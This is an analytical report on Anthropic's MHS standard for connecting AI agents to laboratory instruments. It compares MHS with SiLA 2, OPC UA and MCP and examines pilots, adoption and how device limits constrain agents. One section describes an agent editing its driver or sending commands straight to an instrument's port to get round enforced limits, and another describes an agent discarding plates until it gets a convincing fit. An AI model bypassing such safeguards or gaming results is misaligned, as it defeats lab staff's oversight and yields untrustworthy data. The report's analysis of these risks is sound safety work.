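The company also used discovery to deal with a fault during the workflow. A camera detected bubbles in a tube of master mix, the blend of reagents that all the reactions share. Bubbles spoil pipetting because the robot draws up air instead of liquid. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices, found a centrifuge and proposed over Slack, a workplace messaging service, to spin the bubbles out gently. Nobody had to write this response into the protocol beforehand.

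The recovery also needed a person, however. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compares Anthropic's version, in which the agent finds a centrifuge on the network and sends it commands, with Tetsuwan's own report. In the company's report, the centrifuge was outside the robot's working area, so the system sealed the plate and asked a human operator over Slack to carry it there. After the spin, it asked the operator to carry it back. Both versions can be true, but a laboratory planning to run overnight would want to know that the recovery needed someone on site.

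Tetsuwan also used the equipment to improve its compiler. When a robot draws up a large volume and releases it in several portions, the portions vary slightly, and the compiler has to predict by how much. Manufacturers publish precision figures, but these cannot cover every liquid and volume. The company measured 9,143 dispenses across 300 types of transfer, four liquids and 1,508 conditions, about six per condition. Its refined model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification did.

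Tetsuwan and Anthropic published different versions of the supporting statistic. Tetsuwan reported that its model beat the manufacturer's figures in 33 of 45 sessions held back for testing, with a *p*-value of about 0.003. Anthropic gave 31 of 45 and about 0.001. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each model were equally likely to win any session. For 33 wins, the exact value is 0.0025 if lopsided results in either direction count, and 0.0012 if only wins for the new model count. For 31 wins, the values are 0.016 and 0.008. Anthropic's *p*-value therefore fits 33 wins better than 31, which suggests that its count is wrong. The improvement is probably real on either count, though the manufacturer's figures still did better in at least a quarter of the sessions.

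Tetsuwan's more useful finding for other laboratories was that roughly a third of the variation in its data came from evaporation near the edges of the plates, not from pipetting. The company already knew about the effect but had not expected it to be so large. It corrected the experiment by measuring blanks, filling every well to the same starting volume, excluding bubbles from the images and dispensing in random order. Tetsuwan says most of the effort in the project went into designing the experimental loop. A common interface made thousands of measurements practical, but the experiment could still measure the wrong thing even if every instrument followed its commands perfectly.

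### MHS as one network among several

Strands Robots is a software library that handles coordination by letting a developer give an agent a robot as one of its tools. By default, requesting a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, starts a simulation on the developer's computer. Changing one setting makes the same agent code control the real arm.

To coordinate several robots, the developer connects them to a mesh, a network on which each robot can share its presence, state and camera images with the others. An agent on the mesh can ask another robot for its state, send it an instruction in plain language, broadcast to all the robots or trigger an emergency stop for all of them. Simulated and real machines can share a mesh, so a laboratory could rehearse a handoff between a real liquid handler and a simulated arm before risking a real arm.

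The mesh can use different systems, called backends, to carry its messages. Zenoh, the default, connects robots directly on a local network and is fast enough for a person to steer one remotely. AWS IoT Core, a cloud service, links robots in different places, gives each robot its own security certificate and keeps an online record of which robots are present. In the version for preview participants, MHS is a third choice. A developer selects it by changing the backend name, and Strands Agents says the agent's code stays the same.

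That makes MHS easy to try for a developer who already uses the library. It also makes MHS look more like Zenoh than it is. Zenoh carries messages and leaves their content to the programs at either end, while an MHS driver also describes the device. According to Strands Agents, read and write commands, discovery and shared state will all pass through the mesh, and devices will declare their safety limits. Its account doesn't mention the reference file. An agent that switched to the MHS backend but never received the file could operate a new instrument without the facts that the instrument's owner had written down.

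The same code can also behave differently on different networks. A program that stops an arm in time over a local connection might stop it too late when the message travels through a distant data centre. Amazon makes its claim about steering speed only for Zenoh. Developers would still have to test the timing on the backend they planned to use.

### Does integration really take "hours or minutes"?

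The pilots give three times to set against Anthropic's claim.

| Laboratory | What the researchers connected | Time with MHS | Their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | One more camera, on a rig that already used MHS | Minutes | Days |
| Carnegie Mellon | Three instruments and monitoring cameras | About eight hours | Several weeks for a vendor's setup |
| University of Washington | Six instruments | Under a week | Earlier attempts that took weeks and failed |

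These figures are for different jobs. The "minutes" figure is for adding one device, a camera, after someone had already done the groundwork, and cameras are among the easier devices to add. Starting from nothing took a working day in one laboratory and up to a week in another. If Song's week had 40 working hours, he averaged less than seven hours per instrument. It is therefore fair to say that setting up one instrument takes hours, but safer to allow days for a bench with several.

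Song's experience comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because the same person tried both ways. But he had presumably learned something from the failures, and Bast credits both the agent and the common interface for making setup faster. To separate the agent's effect from the interface's, someone would have to time the same model setting up the same instruments with and without MHS.

The savings should also grow as laboratories reuse one another's drivers. If a manufacturer shipped a driver with the instrument, connecting it might take minutes, even on a new bench. The user would still have to describe the local setup in an interview, which could easily take longer than installing the software if the machine is unfamiliar.

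All three times cover only the first setup. They exclude keeping drivers working after software updates and checking whether the connected instruments produce trustworthy data. For Tetsuwan, checking the data was the larger part of the project. If a laboratory spent six weeks on integration and six on validation, cutting integration to a day would save nearly half the total time. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the fall from weeks to hours suggests.

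## How does MHS differ from earlier instrument standards, and who is adopting it?

Standards for integrating laboratory and factory devices existed before MHS, so Anthropic's statement in presenting it that "so far there has been no standardized way to integrate them" is wrong if taken literally. By 1999, a committee of the standards body ASTM had turned a recommended set of commands for laboratory equipment into a standard called LECIS. According to Layne (2001), in *Firepower in the Lab*, LECIS defined how equipment should behave and which messages should coordinate it. The SiLA (Standardization in Lab Automation) consortium released its first standards in 2009, and SiLA 2 followed in 2018. Factories have OPC UA, and makers of oscilloscopes and power supplies have SCPI, a common syntax for text commands.

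Laboratories lack a standard that most of their instruments support. Several earlier standards have only partly filled this gap, and MHS would have to do better.

### How SiLA 2 describes an instrument

SiLA 2 divides the software into a server, which offers an instrument's functions in groups called features, and a client, such as a scheduling program, which uses them. *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server*, published in 2020, gives the example of a magnetic stirrer, whose server would have one feature for heating, one for stirring and a standard one that every server must include. The client uses the standard feature to fetch documentation on the other two, then bases its commands on that documentation.

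Each feature contains commands and properties. A command is an action, listed with the parameters it needs, the values it returns and the errors that may occur. A property is a value that the client can read. In the documentation for CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*, the number of positions on a valve is a property that stays fixed while the server runs, and the flow rate of a syringe pump is one that changes. A client can subscribe to the flow rate and receive each new value without sending another request.

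Developers write a feature as an XML file, which is text with labelled fields that software can parse. In *SiLA 2 going fancy with features*, mcroissant points out that programmers can also generate the backbone of the server's code from this file, and that an industry can use it to agree on one interface for a type of equipment. Two shakers from rival companies could then accept the same heating commands.

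SiLA 2 also has discovery. SiLA's *Standards to Power the Lab* describes a client that first queries the network for the servers present, then queries each server for its capabilities. It also describes a job much like the plate transfers in the BCA assay. A laboratory's information system commands a plate handler to load a plate reader and starts the measurement once it receives the reply "finished successfully". Afterwards, it has the handler put the plates into storage.

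### OPC UA, the Web of Things and PyLabRobot

OPC UA, a standard from industrial automation, represents a machine as a set of linked objects. Its companion specifications define which objects a given type of equipment should have, and the one for laboratories is the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS). According to the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA LADS Terms*, the central object in LADS is the functional unit, a group of functions that work together towards one outcome and usually serve one user at a time. A heated shaker could be a functional unit with a temperature controller, a speed controller and a sensor for each. Another object, the program manager, stores run templates and results.

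OPC UA can easily express temperature limits. The OPC Foundation's *SetTemperature variable*, from a companion specification for other equipment, gives all devices of that type the same name and unit (degrees Celsius) for the target temperature, and each device reports its own range.

The Web of Things Thing Description is a format for describing connected devices in general. It is published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the main standards for the web, and version 1.1 became an official recommendation in December 2023. A Thing Description is a structured text file that lists a device's properties, actions and events, along with how to reach each one over common network protocols. A property can have a unit, a minimum, a maximum and a plain-language description. In a March 2025 email to a W3C mailing list, Winkler (2025), in *WG*, wrote that Deutsche Telekom was already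 running a description format for agents and tools, based on the Web of Things, at scale. Winkler doesn't mention laboratory instruments.

PyLabRobot, an open-source Python library, controls different brands of robot without any agreement among their manufacturers. A researcher writes "aspirate" or "dispense" once, and a separate piece of code for each brand, called a backend, translates the call into that machine's own commands. The library also stores the dimensions of common plates and tip racks, so it already holds some physical knowledge that software can use in calculations. However, its contributors have to work out each machine's commands themselves and update the backends when a manufacturer changes them.

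### One temperature limit, written twice

Suppose that the laboratory with the heated shaker wanted to declare its 70 °C limit in SiLA 2. Leaving out the surrounding command, the target temperature could look like this:

```xml
<Parameter>
  <Identifier>TargetTemperature</Identifier>
  <DisplayName>Target Temperature</DisplayName>
  <Description>Temperature of the metal block under the plate.</Description>
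  <DataType>
    <Constrained>
      <DataType><Basic>Real</Basic></DataType>
      <Constraints>
        <MaximalInclusive>70</MaximalInclusive>
        <Unit>
          <Label>°C</Label>
          <Factor>1</Factor>
          <Offset>273.15</Offset>
          <UnitComponent>
            <SIUnit>Kelvin</SIUnit>
            <Exponent>1</Exponent>
          </UnitComponent>
        </Unit>
      </Constraints>
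    </Constrained>
  </DataType>
</Parameter>
```

A client uses the factor and offset to convert the value to kelvins. If a client sends 95, the server should return an error and leave the heater's setting unchanged. Outsiders can't write the MHS equivalent because Anthropic hasn't published the syntax, but they can compare the SiLA 2 version with Anthropic's description of MHS.

| | SiLA 2 | MHS, as publicly described |
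|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | The client calls a command and supplies the target temperature | The agent writes a value |
| Unit | A structured field, with a conversion to SI units | Anthropic has not mentioned a field for units |
| 70 °C limit | A number in the feature definition | The reference file lists the limits that will be enforced, in an unknown form |
| Explanation in words | A description field, which the feature's developer fills in | Tags, which the device's user fills in, alone or with an agent |
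| Samples run 2 °C cooler than the block | Could go in the description field | Could go in a tag |
| What software generates | Server code, from the feature definition | The reference file, from the tags |
| Discovery | Yes | Yes |

Most of the right-hand column predates MHS, including typed commands, units, ranges, discovery, and limits that software can read from the instrument. For example, INHECO's *ODTC Firmware Command Set*, written for a thermocycler with an older SiLA interface, listed a parameter called "LimitsTempControl" in its change log in 2014.

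Free text also predates MHS. The description field above would accept a sentence about the 2-degree difference, and every MCP tool has a natural-language description that the model reads. MHS changes who writes the text and what it covers. A SiLA 2 feature usually describes every machine that offers it, and its developer may never have seen this laboratory's shaker. The technician who knows that plates warp above 70 °C would not normally edit the XML, but in MHS she can put that fact in a tag, and the next agent gets it from the reference file.

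This small addition kept the shaker's samples at the right temperature, and it is most of what is new in MHS. An agent could have set the temperature just as well through SiLA 2.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more critical of SiLA 2 in *LAP*, which proposes a new protocol for agents and instruments. They argue that SiLA 2 has no mechanism for physical safety limits and no concept of reserving an instrument. Both criticisms seem overstated, since the XML above contains a limit and one of SiLA's optional published features lets a client lock a server for its own use. Their related point about hazards is stronger. An agent can't tell from a maximum of 70 whether exceeding it would warp a plate or start a fire, and SiLA 2 has no standard way to grade the danger.

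### Why the older standards did not end the problem

A standard helps a laboratory only if someone has implemented it for the laboratory's instruments. In 2020, according to *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server*, very few devices came with a SiLA 2 server, so laboratories needed translators between SiLA 2 and the vendors' own protocols. In a typical case, described in *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* (2022), researchers who wanted to run a system of 48 small bioreactors through SiLA 2 first had to write a server that translated commands for the system's RS-232 serial port.

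The situation has probably improved since then, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening (SLAS) lets people who work with standards rate them from 1 to 5. SiLA scores 4 for adoption but only 3 for vendor support. The people who rate a standard are presumably more likely than most to use it. Berger's master's thesis, supervised partly at the drug company Roche, still describes many research laboratories as relying on a mix of manual and automated steps and vendor-specific software.

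Well-funded automated laboratories have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues describe A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley whose control software manages 28 devices of 16 types through hand-coded adapters. They also describe a search for laser materials in which laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka made and tested more than 1,000 candidates. The search used software that controls devices through SiLA 2, but connecting the sites still took custom work that would not carry over to a new instrument or partner.

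Nearly every manufacturer of laboratory equipment follows one standard, which sets the base of a microplate at 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres. One company's robot can therefore load another company's reader. Incentives probably explain much of why software is less standardized. Manufacturers would struggle to sell a plate that fitted only one brand of machine, but software that works with only one brand can help them keep customers.

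MHS does not change that incentive, but AI models have now made drivers much easier to write. The same models could presumably write SiLA 2 servers about as quickly, so the pilots' short integration times are only weak evidence for choosing MHS over SiLA 2.

### How others have connected language models to instruments

Other groups were connecting language models to laboratory equipment before the preview. The most direct method is to give the model the instrument's manual. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used ChatGPT to write the control code for a single-pixel camera, which builds an image from many readings of one detector. For an instrument with a non-standard interface, they put the manufacturer's documentation into the prompt and corrected the code as the equipment responded. The code later recorded a scanning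 photocurrent image, which maps the current that light produces at each point of a sample.

The researchers assembled the hardware themselves, explained to the model how the system worked, and tested the code one step at a time. The method also depends on a decent manual. Zhu and colleagues describe this problem in Coscientist, an earlier chemistry agent that had to interpret the vendor's documentation for every new instrument. An MHS reference file should spare the agent that work if its contents are better than the manual's.

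A more common method is to place an MCP server in front of the laboratory's existing software. *NIMO Controller* (2026) describes a program that uses this method for self-driving laboratories, which choose and run their own experiments. The paper's reasons for choosing MCP are practical and have little to do with instruments: many agent frameworks already support it, its specification is public, and a server can run on a remote machine.

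*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a larger MCP server, with over 40 tools, for a laboratory system called EOS. Tools that only read information run automatically, while those that change something need the user's approval. The researchers tested the agent in three simulated scenarios. In one, it created and ran a colour-mixing campaign, and in the other two it created protocols for chemical separations. These simulations show that the agent can build a workable plan, but not how it would cope with physical problems such as a bubble or a jammed tray.

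The aim at the Elettra synchrotron in Trieste, a particle accelerator that produces intense light for experiments, is to keep the existing control system, TANGO, and add MCP to it. TANGO handles thousands of power supplies, vacuum devices and other components. In *From TANGO Devices to LLM Tools*, Bogani (2026) argues that screens and scripts for human operators will not scale to the upgraded machine, and proposes presenting TANGO devices to a language model as tools. Each tool has a name, a list of typed parameters and a description in ordinary language.

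A manufacturing study offers some support for Anthropic's preference for plain language. Engineers have long built formal models of what a machine can do, in which every term has a strict definition. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) argue that these models take considerable manual effort and that language models often can't use them easily. They tried MCP instead on a small-scale production system, but this was an early prototype, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

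MCP's weakness is that it was designed for software tools in general. Zhu and colleagues note that if a tool returns the number 25, the protocol doesn't require it to include a unit, such as degrees Celsius or kilopascals. The Science Context Protocol (*SCP*, 2025), developed by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, therefore adds provisions for laboratory devices and for coordinating several agents. It routes requests through a central hub. Zhu and colleagues count more than 1,600 tools on the platform that uses it, though many are software.

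Zhu and colleagues' own design, the Lab Agent Protocol, gives each instrument a signed card. The card lists the instrument's capabilities, physical limits and calibration, and includes phrases such as "measure crystal structure" to help an agent match a goal to a machine. Every measurement must include a unit and an estimate of its uncertainty. The protocol was only a specification in June 2026, and its designers acknowledge that they had argued for its benefits but not tested them.

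OpenMHP, an open-source project with no link to Anthropic, comes closest to MHS as publicly described. An agent interviews an instrument's owner and writes a package containing plain-language instructions, a structured list of settings and limits, and, where useful, extracts from the manual. OpenMHP treats actions separately from settings, so opening a lid can be described as an action rather than as setting a value. The agent loads a description in stages to save space in the model's input. The developers say a laboratory with 2,000 devices takes up about as much of that space as one with two.

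OpenMHP also has adapters for SiLA 2, OPC UA and PyLabRobot. So far, its developers have tested the software only against simulators and stand-ins for the vendors' programs, and they advise supervising it when it runs on real hardware.

Together, these projects make it fairly clear that language models can operate instruments through several kinds of interface, but none of them compares the interfaces. A useful experiment would have one model perform the same tasks on the same shaker using a SiLA 2 definition, an MCP tool and an MHS reference file in turn, and count its mistakes. Also testing the SiLA 2 definition with the owner's notes pasted in would show how much of any improvement came from the notes alone.

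### A new standard or an extension?

The main argument for a new standard, made by Zhu and colleagues, is that earlier standards assume a client whose programmer already knows which command to send. A scheduler needs only the parameter's name, unit and range, because a person worked out the right temperature in advance. An agent told to "keep these samples at 37 °C" has to work out that temperature itself, so it needs to know how the block's temperature differs from the liquid's. A new standard can be designed around such knowledge from the start. A small group can also revise it faster than a consortium whose members have products to protect.

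Zhu and colleagues' design still uses the older standards. Its new protocol wraps SiLA 2 and OPC UA, and its instrument card is an extended Thing Description.

In April 2026, four months before the MHS preview, the OPC Foundation (2026), which maintains OPC UA, announced that it would convert all of its more than 430 companion specifications into formats that AI systems can search and use through MCP. Manufacturers spent years agreeing on what each setting in those specifications means, and a new standard would have to borrow those definitions or develop its own. Vendors have also started to add connections. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces an MCP interface that gives agents access to OPC UA data.

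SiLA has apparently not responded to MHS in public, but it has a working group on AI. The group's contact, Tom Kissling, works at Roche, which owns Genentech, one of the MHS pilot laboratories. In principle, SiLA could copy the most distinctive part of MHS by adding an optional feature with one property that returns the owner's notes about the machine. Existing clients could ignore the feature, and an agent that read the notes would get the warning about the clamp.

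Manufacturers' strongest objection to another standard is the upkeep. A company that supports three standards on 20 instruments has 60 interfaces to test whenever it changes its firmware. Adapters can reduce this work. One general adapter between SiLA 2 and MHS could make every SiLA 2 instrument available to MHS agents, and laboratories would then only have to add their tags. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention such an adapter, SiLA 2 or OPC UA. The omission is surprising because an adapter would give MHS ready-made connections and let Anthropic concentrate on the descriptions.

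The older standards are also more open for now. An engineer can download the SiLA 2 specification today, while a manufacturer that wants to support MHS has to apply to Anthropic first. SiLA 2 has implementations in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. When noze checked in late August, developers had updated the C# and Python versions that month.

### Who has committed to MHS, and how far

At the launch, Anthropic named nine makers of instruments, robots and related software or computers, not counting Amazon, which supports MHS through Strands Robots. The announcement describes each company's involvement in different terms, so the table lists the companies building support first, then those testing, planning and exploring it, in that order.

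| Company | Product | Status at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tecan | Fluent liquid handlers | Adding support so that agents can find and operate them directly |
| Automata | LINQ, a laboratory automation platform | Adding support, to handle instrument errors |
| MBF Bioscience | ScanImage microscope software | Building and testing a driver, which customers can't yet get |
| Hugging Face | LeRobot robotics library | Adding support |
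| Raspberry Pi | Several of its small computers and accessories | Enabling support after successful tests of a camera driver |
| QIAGEN | QIAsymphony Connect, which purifies DNA and RNA | Experimenting with a working proof of concept |
| Doosan Robotics | Robotic arms | Testing, including for quality checks and tasks shared between robots |
| Universal Robots | Its robotics platform | Has had early access and plans to add support |
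| Danaher | Smart instruments and autonomous laboratories | Exploring possible uses |

Anthropic didn't describe any of the nine as having a finished product with MHS support on general sale. "Adding support" is a commitment to a product, but without a date. QIAGEN has a working proof of concept but could still decide not to release it. Its purpose is also fairly modest, since it is meant to help laboratories diagnose faults and to guide a human operator through recovery.

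Danaher's adoption of MHS is the easiest to overstate. The Next Web lists Danaher among the companies that have been trying MHS, but Anthropic writes only that it and Danaher are "actively exploring" how MHS could help with Danaher's instruments and laboratories. If that led to products, it could matter more than most entries in the table, because Danaher owns several large instrument makers, including Beckman Coulter and Molecular Devices.

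Automata may bring MHS to more instruments than its single row suggests, because its LINQ platform coordinates machines from many manufacturers. MHS support in LINQ could let agents use instruments whose makers have never considered the standard. However, the agents might receive only the information LINQ passes on, and they would still lack a manufacturer's knowledge of its own machine unless somebody wrote it down.

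Thermo Fisher Scientific, one of the largest suppliers of laboratory equipment, isn't on the list. It makes the plate reader and the robotic arm that the Carnegie Mellon team connected, so a laboratory that writes and maintains its own drivers can evidently use MHS without the manufacturer's involvement.

Anthropic's page still described all nine companies in the same words on 20 November 2026. This is weak evidence that none of them has made progress since August, because the page is a launch announcement and may not have been updated. Even a finished driver might be available only to preview participants at first, as Amazon's version of Strands Robots is.

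## What keeps an agent within a device's limits?

A laboratory can hold an agent to the heated shaker's 70 °C limit in two ways. It can state the limit in the reference file, which works only if the agent interprets the sentence correctly and still takes it into account six hours into a run. It can also enforce the limit in the driver, so that a request for 95 °C fails whatever the agent's reason for making it.

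### Advice and enforcement

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on their experience running agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Written instructions can't enforce a limit, because the model may misapply them. The device's firmware or the facility's control system should enforce it where possible, and otherwise fixed code between the agent and the device should.

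MHS's partners say that the bounds, interlocks and emergency stops a device declares stay in force whatever commands the model sends. Strands Agents writes that agents "inherit and operate within them by default". QuEra relied on these limits, with people setting the bounds, when it gave an agent control of about $700,000 of laser equipment.

The shaker's 70 °C maximum is a bound. An interlock might stop a centrifuge from spinning with its lid open, but the shaker can't have one for its plate clamp because it has no sensor to detect the clamp. An emergency stop halts a machine regardless of what any program is doing, and the machine stays halted until somebody resets it.

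On an industrial arm, the emergency stop is usually a red button wired to work even if the controlling computer has crashed. The network-wide emergency stop in Strands Robots could be useful when several machines are moving, but its message has to cross the network and reach working software at the other end, so a laboratory would still need the buttons.

The words "by default" in Amazon's statement suggest that somebody can change the arrangement. If the agent can change it, the limit is only advisory again. An agent with command-line access to a laboratory computer might be able to edit the driver, or bypass it by sending commands straight to the instrument's port. It could do this without bad intentions, because a programming agent that meets an error often looks for another way to finish the task.

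*PUDA* (2026), which describes control software for automated laboratories, addresses the first possibility by letting agents choose named commands and supply values, but not rewrite device-control code during an experiment. For the second, Du and colleagues suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, agents can only read values through the gateway, and staff allow changes to particular settings when a task requires them. Changing the agent's code cannot remove this restriction. Anthropic has not said whether MHS includes anything similar.

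### Limits that a maximum does not cover

A well-enforced limit can still be too high, because a machine that can survive the manufacturer's maximum shouldn't necessarily run at it all night. The physics research software in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) therefore uses limits that the equipment can sustain. It also rejects a proposed experiment if the agent leaves out a required setting, because a default, though more convenient, might not suit the sample.

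Some harm builds up over many permitted commands. In *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, says that MHS enforces device-level limits so that an agent can't accidentally bleach a sample with too much laser power. Bleaching also depends on how long the light stays on. Suppose the driver limits the laser to 10 milliwatts and each image takes one second. One image delivers at most 10 millijoules, but 500 images of the same spot deliver up to 5 joules without breaking the limit. To prevent this, the driver would have to keep a running total of the energy delivered to each sample, and somebody would have to tell it when the sample changed.

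The same example shows why giving an agent read-only access isn't always harmless. Reading a thermometer changes nothing, but reading a new image from this microscope requires shining a laser at the fish. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that laboratories should classify commands by their physical effects instead of their labels.

QuEra used a different method when its agent was tuning a laser. The system let the agent try settings that might make the laser lose its lock, detected each loss and restored the previous setting. This is a sensible way to explore when a failure takes a few seconds to fix. It would not help with a warped plate or a bleached sample, which no command can restore.

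### The Carnegie Mellon pilot

A Carnegie Mellon University team ran the most direct published test of safe behaviour under MHS. According to noze, the team connected a CyBio FeliX liquid handler, a Varioskan LUX plate reader, a Spinnaker robotic arm and monitoring cameras. The equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces.

According to noze, the team spent eight hours of setup on the drivers and the layer that coordinates them, while *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes the same eight hours as the time taken to reach the first complete dilution curve.

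Before running an experiment, the researchers deliberately created six faults. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The table lists each fault and the trouble it could plausibly have caused, which is this report's inference.

| Fault | What could have happened without a block |
|---|---|
| Missing plate | The liquid handler pipettes onto its own work surface |
| Rotated plate | The gripper jams, or every result belongs to the wrong well |
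| Plate reader busy | The arm pushes a plate into an occupied or closed tray |
| Disconnected camera | Later mistakes go unseen |
| Unreachable device | The run stops halfway, with samples left standing |
| Active emergency stop | A machine moves towards the person who pressed the button |

The agent then ran a serial dilution, in which each well holds a fixed fraction of the concentration in the one before. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug, so that the demonstration was safe and easy to see. The highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre, and there the measurement saturated, meaning that more dye no longer produced a proportionally stronger signal. The fitted curve had an R² below 0.9. (R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, with 1 for a perfect match.)

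The agent rejected the result, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one with a top concentration of 100. If each step halved the concentration, as is common, the new series left out the saturated 200 and added a weaker dilution. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it. Nobody intervened at any point. Anthropic reports that experiments on the bench now run about three times faster.

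An expert would probably have made the same correction. The team had designed the workflow to let the agent adjust the range, so the agent wasn't exceeding its authority. But equipment limits didn't affect the decision, since 200 and 100 were equally safe for the machines. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates three permissions that the agent used: judging whether a measurement was good enough, using another plate and changing the experiment. Little is lost by allowing all three when the sample is dye, but with a patient's only tissue sample, a laboratory might allow the first and require a person for the other two.

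Limiting repeats also has a scientific purpose, because an agent allowed to discard plates until one gives a good fit can produce a convincing curve from noisy data. Carnegie Mellon's agent had a physical reason to reject its first plate. A laboratory could require such a reason for every rejection, set a maximum number of repeats and keep the rejected data.

### What six faults can show

The six faults are a reasonable choice because all of them could easily happen on a working bench. The same system also went on to complete an experiment and produce a curve, so it did not pass the fault test simply by blocking every action.

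However, all six faults concern the state of the bench, and none involves a value outside its permitted range, so the test is better evidence about interlocks than about bounds. It provides little evidence about faults that begin after the machines are moving, such as a plate slipping from the gripper or a camera failing halfway through a transfer. Stopping a run safely is also harder than blocking it before it starts, because an arm that halts mid-transfer is still holding the plate.

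The number of faults tested is also small. If the six had been a random sample of independent faults, a system that missed a proportion *p* of all faults would have blocked all six with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>6</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 39%. Six successes are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that misses more than a third of faults. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% or higher would take 59 successes in a row.

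The faults weren't a random sample, either. The people who chose them presumably knew which checks they had built, so the result is even weaker evidence about faults nobody foresaw. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, class the MHS preview with other companies' accounts of their own systems. They consider such accounts good evidence that a design exists, but warn that the accounts often lack independent replication and complete counts of attempts.

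It also isn't clear how much credit MHS deserves. noze treats the six blocks as evidence about the limits the driver enforces. A driver could report an unreachable device, but spotting a rotated plate probably took a camera and code that compared its image with the expected position. That code may well have been in the coordination layer the team wrote itself. If so, another laboratory that installed the same drivers wouldn't automatically get the same protection.

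### The plate reader with no programming interface

Anthropic says that MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, but the Carnegie Mellon reader had only an on-screen program. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* confirms that the team operated the reader through its graphical interface. The driver could then offer the agent ordinary commands, though the manufacturer had never provided any.

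The two accounts are consistent if the requirement applies to what MHS receives rather than what the manufacturer sold. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini, more loosely, that equipment without a programming interface can't connect to MHS "out of the box". A laboratory can build the missing interface if the instrument has a program on a computer, but this would be much harder for a centrifuge that has only a dial.

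Limits are harder to enforce when the driver operates an instrument through its on-screen program. The driver has to tell from the display whether the reader is busy, and an unexpected message box could cover that information or receive a click meant for another button. A person can also change a setting in the same program during a run, and the driver's limit wouldn't apply because it covers only commands that pass through the driver.

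### Two permitted commands and a collision

Bounds set separately for each device can fail when the devices share a space. For example, a liquid handler's pipetting head hangs from a gantry, an overhead frame that moves it from side to side above the work surface, or deck. A robotic arm reaches in from the left to collect plates. The following dimensions are invented.

Let *g* be the position of the pipetting head and *a* the position of the arm's gripper, both in millimetres from the left edge of the deck. The gantry's driver accepts any *g* from 0 to 1,000. The arm's driver accepts any *a* from 0 to 300. Because of their widths, the head and the gripper have to stay at least 200 millimetres apart whenever the arm is over the deck:

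|*g* − *a*| ≥ 200

An agent sends the arm to 250 to pick up a plate while the head is at 700. This is within the arm's bounds and leaves a gap of 450. A second program then sends the head to 200, within the gantry's bounds, to begin the next pipetting step. At half a metre per second, the head uses up the spare distance in half a second and hits the gripper shortly afterwards, even though both drivers have enforced their limits correctly.

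Tighter bounds would not solve this. To keep the machines apart at all times, the laboratory would have to confine the head to positions of 500 or more. The head could then never pipette into the plate at 250, which the arm has come to collect. The safe range for each machine depends on where the other one is, and two separate ranges can't express that.

An interlock can express a limit that depends on another device's position if one driver can read that position. The gantry's driver could refuse any target below 500 unless the arm is clear of the deck, and the arm's driver could apply the matching rule to the gantry. But if both drivers check at the same moment, each finds the other machine out of the way, so both machines start moving and may collide.

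Programmers usually handle this with a lock, a record that only one program can hold at a time. Du and colleagues recommend a common lock to stop two programs from commanding one instrument at once. Here the lock would have to cover the deck, and each machine would need to hold it before entering. They also want a lock to "expire safely" if its holder fails, which is tricky for a physical space. If the arm's program crashes with the gripper still over the deck, releasing the lock after a minute could let the gantry hit it. The lock should be released only when a sensor or a person confirms that the arm is out.

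A technician could write "do not move the head while the arm is over the deck" in a tag in the MHS description, and a careful agent would follow it. But the second program in the example might not be an agent, in which case it would never read the tag. An enforceable version of the rule would have to refer to another device and one of its values. The shared state that Janelia uses would make this technically possible, but Anthropic has not said whether a device's interlocks can refer to other devices. The liquid handler's manufacturer couldn't write the rule in advance, because it doesn't know which arm a customer will buy or where they will mount it.

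Other designs put the check above the individual devices. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first tries a plan in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory. The model includes the clearances between objects, and the system blocks gantry paths that risk a collision. This would catch the example above, provided both commands were part of the plan and somebody had updated the model since the arm last moved.

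*LAP* proposes an instrument card that includes reservation flags. Reserving both machines for one agent would keep the second program out, but that agent could still send both commands itself, so the laboratory would also need the rule about distance.

Zihao Song's arm and liquid handler at the University of Washington pass plates without colliding, so people can prevent collisions on a particular bench. Anthropic describes the handoff as an integration that Song built. Nothing suggests that the two device descriptions were enough on their own.

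### Who sets the limits and who answers for them?

Putting limits in the driver makes them firmer, but somebody still has to choose them. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks the driver may be the right place for them, and that putting them there moves the governance decision "to whoever defines those limits". Ashley advises buyers to ask who writes the constraints, who reviews changes, and how the supplier controls and reports them.

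The right temperature limit for the heated shaker could depend on at least three people. The manufacturer's engineer knows that the heater is safe up to 99 °C, and the technician knows that the laboratory's plates warp above 70 °C. A purchasing officer may since have switched to cheaper plates that warp at 65 °C, without knowing that the shaker had a limit. If an agent then ruins a batch at 68 °C, the fault is that nobody was responsible for reviewing the limit when the plates changed. The driver worked, the agent stayed within the set limit, and the technician's figure was right when she gave it.

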